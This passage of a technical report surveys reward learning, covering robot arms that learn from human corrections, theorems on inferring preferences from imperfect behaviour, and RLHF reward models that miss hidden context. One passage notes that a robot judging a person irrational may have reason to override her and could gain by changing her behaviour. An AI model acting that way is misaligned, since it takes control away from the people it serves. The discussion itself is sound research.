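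Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which twelve people guided a real Franka arm by hand. The robot either only asked for a demonstration, showed the path it would take and then asked, or named the neglected feature and then asked. The researchers scored the learned reward by the paths it selected, on a scale from the worst available path to the best. The score rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it only asked and by 0.016 when it showed its path first (p < 0.001 for both comparisons).

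The gain was small, and most of it came from how the software weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers ignored the change in attention and treated all demonstrations alike, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature mainly gave the robot a good reason to assume that people were attending to it. People who had only watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem.

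The wording of the question also caused problems. Some participants took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. Their demonstrations pushed the estimate in opposite directions. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the results don't show what happens when the detection method picks the wrong one.

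### Moving the objects instead of the arm

A robot can ask at the right time and still misunderstand the answer, because a trace, like a push, has side effects. Ngui and colleagues propose keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person edit the scene. The arm replays the same path while the person moves an object, such as a laptop, until the path becomes acceptable. Since the motion hasn't changed, only the laptop's position can explain why the path is now acceptable. Their system works in extended reality, where a virtual arm can pass through a bad position without breaking anything.

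To use these edits, the software needs a suitable description of the scene. The network in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* takes the coordinates of the robot and the objects as one long list. Ngui and colleagues compared this network with a model they call relational, which measures the position of the robot's hand relative to each object separately. For this model, moving the laptop a foot to the left is the same as moving the hand a foot to the right, so it can learn from either kind of trace. They also tested two graph neural networks, which must learn the relevant relations from the positions of the objects and their corners.

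| What the models had to learn | Traces that moved the robot | Traces that moved the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All models learned it, though one graph network needed more data | Only the relational model learned it as well as from robot traces; the graph networks marked too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model singled out the laptop | The relational model came close to the true feature; the graph networks again marked too wide an area; the older network never linked the feature to the laptop |

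From traces that moved the robot, every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and the cup had stood. Moving the laptop ruled out the cup and the location as explanations, but such edits helped only a model that could represent the difference. Much of the relational model's success comes from inputs its designers built by hand, including each object's type and whether it is open, fragile or hot.

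Another test used only traces that moved the robot arm. The arm had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not when carrying a closed one. The older network has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph networks did best, with almost no error for the closed cup.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. Their experiments therefore show what a model can learn from well-chosen edits, but not whether people would make them. A person who moves the laptop to a convenient spot may also move the cup out of the way, which would bring back the ambiguity the edit was meant to remove.

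### Answering in words

The woman could tell the robot that the cup is too close to her. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes software that can use such a sentence to add a feature. A language model receives the person's words, the robot's current features and a description of the scene. If it judges that the current features don't cover what the person said, it names one new feature and writes the code to compute it. Demonstrations then set the new feature's weight. The model's judgment is another test of whether the existing features explain a correction, based on the meaning of the person's words instead of the effort behind a push.

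The software can also broaden a feature, for example from distance to a laptop to distance to any electronic device, and remove features that no longer matter. The experiments scored the robot's behaviour from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In a small grid world where the only fault was a missing feature, the software scored 1.00, as did an earlier method that can only add features. A single prompt asking the language model to rewrite the whole feature list scored 0.64. When the new feature also had to be broadened, the add-only method fell to 0.77, while the software still scored 1.00. In a separate set of 105 trials, the adding step made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time.

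Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm. They rated the software significantly better at understanding their intent than the add-only method (p = 0.006) and a method that starts with a long list and deletes from it (p = 0.031). The researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, and all were ones most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The software relies on a language model's common sense, which the paper says fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A woman who wants cups to pass on her left because she sees poorly on her right would have to explain this in full. If she said only "not on that side", the language model would probably infer a more common reason.

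### What asking costs the person

Ten traces are a lot to ask of someone who only wanted the cup moved. In the study with the Franka arm, demonstrations averaged about 16 seconds. If a trace takes as long, ten take nearly three minutes. If the lesson then saved her five seconds of holding the arm away on every trip, she would make up the time after about thirty trips. That is worthwhile in a kitchen she uses every day, but hard to justify for a robot she uses once. Some preferences take longer to teach. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people taught a robot how their preferences about distance from a person and from a stove changed with the context. They answered 100 questions for each feature, after 50 for practice.

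False alarms make this worse, since a clumsy push could lead the robot to ask for ten traces about a feature it already has. A short question beforehand would avoid most of this waste. Merker and colleagues suggest a version for demonstrations, in which the robot names the features it is unsure of and asks whether they matter before requesting anything more.

Easier questions also help. In later work, Merker and colleagues compared the workload ratings of people who chose between pairs of paths with those of a separate group who had guided the arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the choices and 31.7 for the demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was also lower for the choices, at 17.4 against 24.2, but with twelve people in each group the difference was not significant.

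In the same study, telling participants which feature to consider made the questions easier to answer and improved the learned reward after ten questions. But some participants disliked judging one feature in isolation, and one was unsure how much priority to give it over the others. In simulations where only one feature needed attention, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse as questions about that feature continued. The answers contained no information about how to trade it off against the others.

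### What the robot has to know before it can ask

With either method by Merker and colleagues, the robot can ask only about features already on its list, so neither would help it in the cup example.

Feature traces don't need a list, but they do need the right raw measurements. The network in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* received the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects around it. If the robot's sensors do not record where the woman is sitting, even a hundred perfect traces will at best teach the network to avoid one region of the room, which will be wrong as soon as she moves her chair. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* has a similar limit, because its prompts instruct the language model to use only objects and properties in the scene description.

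Adding measurements causes a different problem. With only ten traces, a network given many overlapping inputs often relies on the wrong ones. The researchers found it surprisingly hard to train on the arm's positions and the hand's orientation together, so they trained on one or the other. An automatic method for choosing between them picked correctly about 85% of the time. The researchers note that the robot could instead ask the person which kind of measurement matters, which would add one question.

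### Questions the robot never asks

A robot that asks about a correction only when it can't explain it will stay silent if a wrong feature explains the correction well. If a woman wants a cup farther from her and can only move it away by pressing it down, her push is also an efficient way to lower the cup. The robot's estimate of how well its features explain the push, β̂, is then high, so it doesn't ask what she meant.

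Sometimes the user gives no correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a robot that has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop and then meets a scene where a phone overlaps the laptop. Its path avoids both, so the user has no reason to mention the phone. Only when someone takes the laptop away and the robot carries the coffee over the phone does it become clear that the robot hasn't learned to avoid phones. Looking for variation across demonstrations may not catch such gaps either. If the laptop stood in a far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup might hardly vary, and the robot could wrongly infer that the user kept the distance steady on purpose.

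Asking can even create the problem. In Ngui and colleagues' test with the cup beside the laptop, traces that moved the robot taught every model to avoid a place on the table. A robot that had learned this feature could easily explain the next push away from the laptop, so it would have no reason to ask again. Bobu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a robot could check a new feature by testing whether it explains the original correction, but the false feature would pass that test. They also suggested showing the person the feature, or some behaviour based on it, to accept or reject. This would catch the error only if the robot showed what it would do with the laptop somewhere else.

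## Can a learner tell a missing objective from human error?

The woman's sideways push fits badly with every objective the arm can represent. The arm may lack her objective, or she may have pushed clumsily for one it can represent. The confidence estimate β̂ is low in both cases, so β̂ alone doesn't distinguish them. If the arm lacks her objective, it should leave its weights unchanged and either obey her or ask what she meant. If she was only clumsy, it should keep learning from her, and asking her for ten feature traces would waste her time.

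### Four sets of demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues encountered this problem in their 2020 study. Twelve people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above the table. The researchers collected demonstrations in four situations, and the software had the same three features in each: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

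| What people tried to do | Did the software have the feature? | Result from one demonstration | Result from all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights in 10 of 12 cases | Right weights, lower β |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every candidate | Still lower confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High confidence in "avoid the laptop" for some paths, low confidence in everything for others | Low confidence, with "avoid the laptop" slightly ahead |
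| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right weights, fairly high β |

In the first situation, two people brought the cup too close to the laptop. A single good demonstration gave a β of about 100, while all 12 demonstrations together gave about 1. The software still assigned more probability to the right weights as it received more demonstrations. A few careless people can therefore cause a drop in β even when no feature is missing.

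The third situation produced the opposite mistake. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body also kept it well clear of the laptop. The software interpreted these paths, with high confidence, as attempts to protect the laptop. Other participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that cleared their body, and for them confidence stayed low. Confidence differed even though everyone had the same aim and the software lacked the same feature throughout. A robot given only one of the misleading demonstrations would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

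In the last situation, the software had the right feature, but people did not behave as it predicted. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path dropped straight to the table and then ran just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The software treated this as noise, and one demonstration was not enough to identify the right weights. But the gradual lowering may have been a failure to minimise the total distance, or people may have wanted a smooth descent that the feature described poorly. The researchers knew which weights were right only because they had given the instructions.

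### What more demonstrations can fix

Pooling the demonstrations solved the problem with the table, because people had the same aim but strayed from the best path in different ways. It only partly solved the problem with the new starting position, where the result depended on how many people took a misleading path.

Some made-up numbers show how sensitive the result can be. Suppose each misleading path is 20 times as probable under "avoid the laptop" as under random choice, and each of the other paths is 50 times less probable. With seven misleading paths and five others, the odds in favour of "avoid the laptop" are

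20⁷ ÷ 50⁵ ≈ 4 to 1.

With six misleading paths and six that are not, the odds are about 240 to 1 against the wrong objective. If all 12 are misleading, the odds are about 4 quadrillion to 1 in its favour. More demonstrations from a position where the same path keeps clear of both the body and the laptop would therefore make the robot surer of the wrong objective. It needs demonstrations from positions where keeping clear of each requires a different path.

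Bobu and colleagues also conclude that the data must be varied as well as plentiful. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a hypothesis space that lacks the person's objective from a wrong model of how people act. More varied data may not remove this limit.

### One push and three ways to produce it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty affects every method that relies on behaviour alone. They describe a person as an objective and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the objective into acts, including habits, biases and slips:

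behaviour = planner(objective)

Even if the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and so has nothing more to gain by watching, any objective can explain any behaviour when combined with some planner. This is true because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the objective is.

Their paper gives three simple pairs that fit any behaviour. Applied to the woman's sideways push, they are:

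| Her objective | Her planner |
|---|---|
| She values pushing sideways for its own sake | She always does what she values most at that moment |
| She wants nothing | She pushes sideways whatever she wants |
| She dislikes pushing sideways more than anything else | She always does what she dislikes most |

All three pairs predict the push perfectly. The sensible explanation, that she wants more room and is fairly good at getting it, also does, as does the opposite explanation, that she wants the cup close to her body and always chooses the worst action for keeping it there.

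The Boltzmann formula for demonstrations has the same ambiguity. Its probabilities depend on the product of β and θ, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. A person with β = 3 who likes low cups behaves exactly like a person with β = −3 who likes high ones. Engineers rule out the second person by requiring β to be zero or more, a reasonable assumption that no demonstration could support.

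Evidence from another setting cannot resolve this ambiguity, because the competing explanations predict the same behaviour in every setting. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a robot does, there is some objective under which it loses at least half as much as it would by behaving in the worst possible way. The robot cannot rule out that objective without assumptions about the planner.

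### Why simple explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations favours the three pairs in the table, even though those pairs seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the objective.

Any program that produces a planner and an objective can also produce the behaviour by running the planner on the objective, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The contrived pairs are close to that minimum because each is just the behaviour plus a few lines of code. If the shortest program for everything the woman would ever do took a million characters, the program for "she wants nothing and simply does these things" might take a million and fifty.

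A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it must specify how far each of her acts falls short of what she wants, and behaviour alone does not settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. An explanation that treats anchoring as a mistake must specify how large the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and sometimes from one day to the next.

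They label this last part of the argument a conjecture, but they do not need it to show that preferring simpler explanations fails. The mirror image of the sensible explanation differs from it by only two minus signs, so the two programs have almost the same length in any reasonable programming language. A learner therefore cannot use simplicity to tell whether she wants the cup far away or close.

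They also considered ways to exclude the contrived pairs. Penalising slow programs does not remove them. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the objective also fails, since one of the two is very short in each contrived pair. Requiring the planner and objective to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but they expect that other contrived pairs could split the complexity evenly.

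A robot arm is unlikely to conclude that its owner wants nothing, because no engineer would include that as a candidate objective. The theorem still matters to engineers because using β̂ to identify unexplained pushes assumes that people push efficiently towards what they want. If a particular person does not, the robot cannot discover this from its records of her pushes.

### Assumptions that restore the inference

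A learner needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

The Boltzmann model with β of zero or more is one such assumption. It lets the learner separate an objective from random error, but the learner then interprets every systematic bias as either noise or a preference. An engineer can add a known bias to the model, such as a tendency to overvalue the present. The learner can then estimate how strong the bias is, if the engineer has chosen the right kind.

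Researchers can also assign people an objective. Bobu and colleagues did this by asking participants to correct the cup's angle, which let them observe the planner by itself. To use what they learned, they had to assume that people push in much the same way when pursuing their own aims. Others have tried to learn the planner from data and then use it to infer objectives. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 and found it hard in practice, as Skalse and Abate note in their 2024 paper on partial identifiability.

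A learner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning pair. The two objectives are opposites in this game, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were good or bad. But the reader would still have to know what each variable stood for, which is much harder to establish for a human brain.

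Steinhardt and Evans discuss the assumption that people's choices match their values better when they have taken time, sought advice or tried out the options. Under this assumption, a learner would give more weight to a preference someone stated calmly later than to a push they gave the robot while it was carrying the coffee. The assumption doesn't help with a push that nobody has reflected on, and the essay describes turning the idea into safe, workable algorithms as an open problem.

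What the robot assumes also affects who ends up in control. A robot that attributes the push to a missing objective has a reason to defer to the woman, while one that attributes it to irrationality may have a reason to override her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot able to change a person's behaviour can expect to gain by doing so if the person is not fully rational. They present this as the more worrying side of the finding by Milli and colleagues that a robot can serve people better by sometimes disobeying them.

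### Good predictions and wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner can predict a person's behaviour well without understanding her, so an engineer may not avoid these problems by checking whether the robot can predict when and how the woman will push. In their example of 99 days of dull work towards a goal, a learner that mistakes the work for a pleasure is right 99% of the time. A learner that understands the goal could score 100%, but only if it gets every detail of the plan right. If it wrongly expects two days off, it scores 98%, which is lower than the score of the learner with the false theory.

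The learner's false theory leads to wrong predictions when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person takes it, while the learner expects them to keep doing the dull work. In this case, observing the person in a wider range of situations would expose the error.

It would not help with Bob, a long-term smoker in the same essay who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the risks, or believe that he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many situations, including hypothetical ones. Most people would still hesitate to say that he values it, and would not want a household robot to offer him cigarettes. They draw on knowledge about addiction that is hard to write into a model as a formal assumption.

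One objection is that a person's reasons usually show in their behaviour. Someone studying for an exam reads the chapters it will cover, and a learner that understood this aim could predict that. Steinhardt and Evans accept that this is reasonable, but they warn that a learner may gain little from understanding a person's aims if those aims seldom change what the person does next. They give an example from the history of language modelling. Linguists had good grounds to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better. The cases where the tree mattered were too rare to affect the score. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to what the person values and concentrating on those.

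Even deciding what counts as an act involves an assumption. The essay discusses whether a pilot's reflexive blow against an attacker is evidence about his values. The same question arises when a person bats a robot arm away in surprise. Recording the movement as a correction means assuming that it is evidence about what the person values.

### What it means for an inference to be robust

Since no model of human behaviour is exactly right, the cost of a small error matters a great deal. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the question a precise form. The learner assumes that people turn objectives into behaviour by one rule, f, while they really use another, g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on an objective that satisfies

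f(learned objective) = g(true objective).

The assumption f is robust to g if the learned objective is close enough to the true one, whichever objective the person has. The definition also requires that f works when it is correct and that the person never behaves in a way that f rules out.

They tested two standards of closeness. The weaker one requires the learned and true objectives to have the same best policies, where a policy is a plan for what to do in every situation. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The table includes a third common assumption, maximum causal entropy, under which people maximise their reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly.

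| Learner's assumption | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The first row is encouraging for the methods in this report, because a robot with enough data can be quite wrong about β and still rank every policy correctly. It can also be wrong about the exact form of people's errors and still find the best behaviour, provided people usually do the right thing. When the robot has only a few pushes to learn from, β still matters because it sets how far each push should move the weights.

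Systematic biases break the condition in that row. For example, Alice relaxes for eight days before she writes her paper, so she takes the worse action on most days. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice is not guaranteed to learn what she wants, however long it observes her.

### Wrong discounts and wrong dynamics

In the same paper, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the dynamics (what each action leads to). They presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor or model would give a nearly correct objective, and left the question for later work.

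Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that a small error in a learner's assumptions can lead it to learn a very different objective from the true one. They measured the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0, for objectives that rank all policies identically, to 1, for objectives that rank them in opposite orders. If the learner's discount factor or its model of the environment's dynamics is wrong by any amount, however small, no bound below 0.5 holds for the distance between the learned and true objectives. They describe objectives that far apart as nearly unrelated.

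The reason is that some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour at one discount factor but a large effect at another. Let γ be the discount factor and Φ any function that gives each situation a number. Adding

γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward at every step changes nothing, because the terms cancel along the path and leave only a constant that depends on the starting point. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.98 while the woman's own discount factor is 0.99. Let Φ be 1,000 when the cup is close to her body and 0 otherwise. The learner considers the reward with the extra terms equivalent to the reward without them. At 0.99 the terms no longer cancel, and they amount to an extra reward of

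(0.98 − 0.99) × 1,000 = −10

for every step that ends with the cup close to her. If Φ is −1,000 instead, the extra reward is +10. When her real preferences are worth about 1 per step, either addition swamps them, and her behaviour gives the learner no reason to prefer one version to another.

With a Boltzmann learner, this error can stay hidden for some time. The robot's top-rated actions match the human's as long as it repeats the same task and plans with the same wrong discount factor. The error can show up when the robot uses the learned reward in a new setting or an engineer corrects the discount factor.

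Errors about dynamics work in a similar way. Suppose the learner thinks that carrying a cup quickly spills the coffee 2% of the time, when the true figure is 1%. Adding 100 to the reward for every dry trip and subtracting 4,900 for every spill doesn't change the expected value of a fast trip at 2%, since 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 4,900 = 0. At 1%, it raises the expected value by 50.

Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the behaviour itself. Under any continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, nearly opposite objectives can produce almost identical behaviour. Someone at β = 1 who very slightly prefers low cups might push down 50.25% of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers high cups 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the model is enough to confuse the two. This matters because a robot that plans the best path will carry the cup as low or as high as it can, however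 weak the person's preference. Estimating β with the size of θ fixed gives some protection in this example, because such a faint preference would produce a low β.

These results concern guarantees, and a learner without a guarantee may still do well. A robot arm with three weights also can't represent many of the troublesome rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate objectives might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true objective remains a candidate. A short list of candidates limits the damage from a wrong discount factor, but it is also more likely to leave out what the person wants.

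### The case for optimism

Hong and colleagues worried that reward learning would be "ill-fated" if small modelling errors could always ruin the result. Their worst-case theorem seems to confirm this. It uses a contrived person who stays arbitrarily close to the assumed model, and every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take. Even so, the squared error in the learned weights is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of weights.

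The construction gives this person a sharp spike of probability at each recorded action. Each spike can be so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour and leaves slightly different actions unlikely. But a real person who often pushes a robot arm with a force of 10 newtons will also push it with 10.1.

Their more favourable theorem rules out such spikes by requiring probabilities to vary smoothly with the weights:

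expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Berk's theorem, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the weights change. If c is large, actions are informative about the weights and the bound is tight.

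Suppose a person can push a cup up or down by one unit, the weight on height lies between −1 and 1, and the average divergence is 0.02, roughly the divergence between a predicted frequency of 73% and an actual one of 64%. In the Boltzmann model, c is β² times the smallest variance of the feature across the person's options. At β = 1, c is about 0.42, so the expected squared error is at most 0.095, or an error of about 0.3 in the weight. At β = 0.1, c is about 0.01 and the bound is about 4. No two weights in the range have a squared distance above 4, so the bound rules nothing out. The theorem is most useful when people choose fairly consistently, and offers little when β is low.

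Hong and colleagues illustrate the smoothness condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead them to choose vanilla. They found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

Skalse and Abate object to how this result measures error. Doubling every weight can produce a large squared distance, even though the ranking of policies stays the same. Two very small rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate add that the smoothness condition is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish how often it holds. Bobu and colleagues fix the size of the weights, which resolves much of the first objection for robot arms. The objection to the smoothness condition remains open, although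 the experiments give some reason to expect the condition to hold for ordinary biases.

For a robot with a few well-chosen features and varied data, the evidence favours Hong and colleagues' view that a better model of people should usually give a better estimate of what they want. But neither side's theorems apply to the cup robot, because they assume that the true objective is among the candidates. When the software has no feature for distance from the woman's body, there is no correct set of weights to measure error against.

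### Wrong assumptions about what people could have done

A sensible act can also look like an error or a strange preference if the robot has the wrong list of options open to the person. Freedman and colleagues point out that this mistake is easy to detect when the person does something that isn't on the list, and the robot should then return to some safe default behaviour. The mistake is harder to detect when the person's act is on the list but other options are wrongly missing or included.

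Mistakes about which options the person had affect the robot's certainty in different ways. In simulations where the best option was available to the person and on the robot's list, leaving out some of the person's other options tended to make the robot overconfident, while including options the person did not have tended to make it underconfident. The most harmful kind of mistake, which could lead the robot to learn the reverse of the truth, had no typical effect on certainty. Its results overlapped with those of every other kind, so the robot could not recognise it by how certain it was.

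Some mistakes do no harm on average. Suppose a person would choose the same act from either of two lists, and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is then zero, because if confusing the lists in one direction makes the robot perform worse, confusing them in the other direction makes it perform better by the same amount. A particular robot may still perform worse, since its mistake goes in only one direction.

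They also tested a mistake that people might plausibly cause. In a grid world, reaching a square called the goal earned a reward but was not compulsory. The simulated person took the word "goal" literally and considered only routes that ended there, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. When the person took a long route through some lava, the robot drew badly wrong conclusions about the reward and performed worse. It was also less certain than it would have been with the correct list of routes the person had considered. Low certainty was a useful warning in this case, but the problem was the robot's list of routes, and the true objective was among its candidates.

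The β̂ estimate for robot arms depends on a list of this kind because it compares the person's push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the known features. Suppose the woman wants the cup lower but can reach the arm only from the side. The software compares her push with a downward push that she could not have made, so hers seems to take more effort than necessary. The robot may then infer that it lacks a feature when the only error is in its assumption about her reach.

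### What a confidence signal can detect

A low β̂ is evidence that at least one of the robot's assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the error is in its candidate objectives, its model of how people act, or its list of what they could have done. A high β̂ means only that some candidate fits the person's action under those assumptions, and in the demonstrations from the new starting position that candidate was wrong. The test that checks a person's first ten orders has the same weakness, because an order passes whenever some setting of the weights makes it the best action.

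A robot can narrow down the cause by looking for patterns in the pushes that its features don't explain. If the woman is aiming straight down but is clumsy, her pushes should stray towards her about as often as away from her. The chance of ten in a row straying away from her would then be about one in a thousand. Such a run would be strong evidence against random clumsiness, even if β̂ was no lower than it would be for a clumsy person. But it would not show that she wants more room, because the arm's joints might move more easily in that direction.

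Moving her chair to the other side of the table would help separate these explanations. If her pushes then reverse direction, they depend on where her body is, not on the arm's joints. A planner that makes her err away from her own body wherever she sits could still explain the pushes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. But the engineer now needs to assume only that clumsiness doesn't depend on where a person's body is relative to the cup, which is much easier to defend than the assumption that people push efficiently.

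This check needs a record of where she was sitting, even if the robot's objective has no feature for it. Without that record, her pushes in one direction on Monday and the other on Tuesday would together look like ordinary clumsiness to the robot.

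## Does a larger hypothesis space remove the problem?

The cup robot goes wrong because an engineer gave it a short list of features and left one out. Chatbot developers use large neural networks as reward models instead of writing such a list. These networks learn which aspects of an answer matter, so one might hope that none are missing.

As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers usually start from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. The score is still a weighted sum of features, as on the robot arm, but the network computes the features itself and has thousands of them (4,096 in an early 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 12,288 in GPT-3). Training adjusts both the features and their weights. If people care about accuracy,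 politeness or vocabulary difficulty, some combination of features probably tracks it.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the answers' scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so comparisons cannot show whether two answers are both good or both bad.

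Developers then use the reward model as the target of further training, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, so that training maximises

average score − τ × D(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot)

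D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger τ keeps the chatbot closer to the original. Many papers write β for τ, but this parameter does not describe how people choose.

### Three sources of error

A reward model can be wrong because it cannot represent people's real reward, or because its model of the raters is false. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices come from one set of scores plus random noise, but raters differ in what they want, and some are careless or easily flattered. The comparisons may also not cover the kinds of answer that the chatbot later learns to write.

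The cup robot's missing feature is an error in its set of functions. A bigger network can represent more functions of its inputs, but it can't use information that the inputs leave out. If engineers replaced the robot's one weight with a trillion-parameter network but still fed it only the cup's height, the network would give the same score to any two positions at the same height, even if one was much closer to the woman's body.

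Reward models have a similar gap, since they normally receive the prompt and the answer but no information about the person judging the answer. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with 2,830 questions from real users. For each question, they generated one answer that met the user's particular wishes and one designed not to. The reward models had to pick the first without seeing the user's history. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, compared with 50% for guessing.

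Larger models did not reliably do better. In one family, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 20-billion-parameter one by 3 to 8 points in all three subject areas, though both beat a much smaller version. Even the 76% probably overstates how well the models inferred individual wishes. Ma and colleagues note that personal wishes partly overlap with what most people like, and their human checkers also found the answers that ignored the user somewhat less helpful in general. Giving standard reward models the user's history made them less accurate, because they had not been trained to use it.

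### When the majority gains little and the minority loses a lot

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a passing lapse of judgement.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of benefit and 40% prefer answer B by 5 units. Everyone votes without error, so A gets 60% of the votes. The Bradley–Terry model fits this exactly when

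r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The average benefit of choosing A over B, however, is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

On average, people are better off with B by 1.4 units, but the reward model scores A higher by 0.41. More votes would only make the estimate of that lead more precise, much as Berk's theorem would suggest. A larger network would learn the same lead, because its input text is the same whichever group the rater belongs to.

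Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but could leave a poorer student unaware of how to pay for college.

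They proved that, given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by how often it wins against the alternatives, regardless of how much people gain or lose. The ranking still matches average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Information about the grant breaks this condition because it matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

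No other way of processing error-free votes can always solve the problem. If the minority preferred B by only 0.5 units, A would be better on average, yet the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues are also cautious about treating average benefit as the goal, since it gives more influence to people with extreme preferences.

Inconsistency in raters' choices can show how strong their preferences are. If everyone in the example follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, people who prefer A by 1 unit choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 5 units almost always choose B. A's share of the vote falls to 44%, and the reward model correctly scores B higher. At β = 3, A's share is 57%, and the reward model wrongly scores A higher again. The ranking switches at a β of about 1.6.

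Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a training method delivers, in the worst case. If benefits run from 0 to 1 and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

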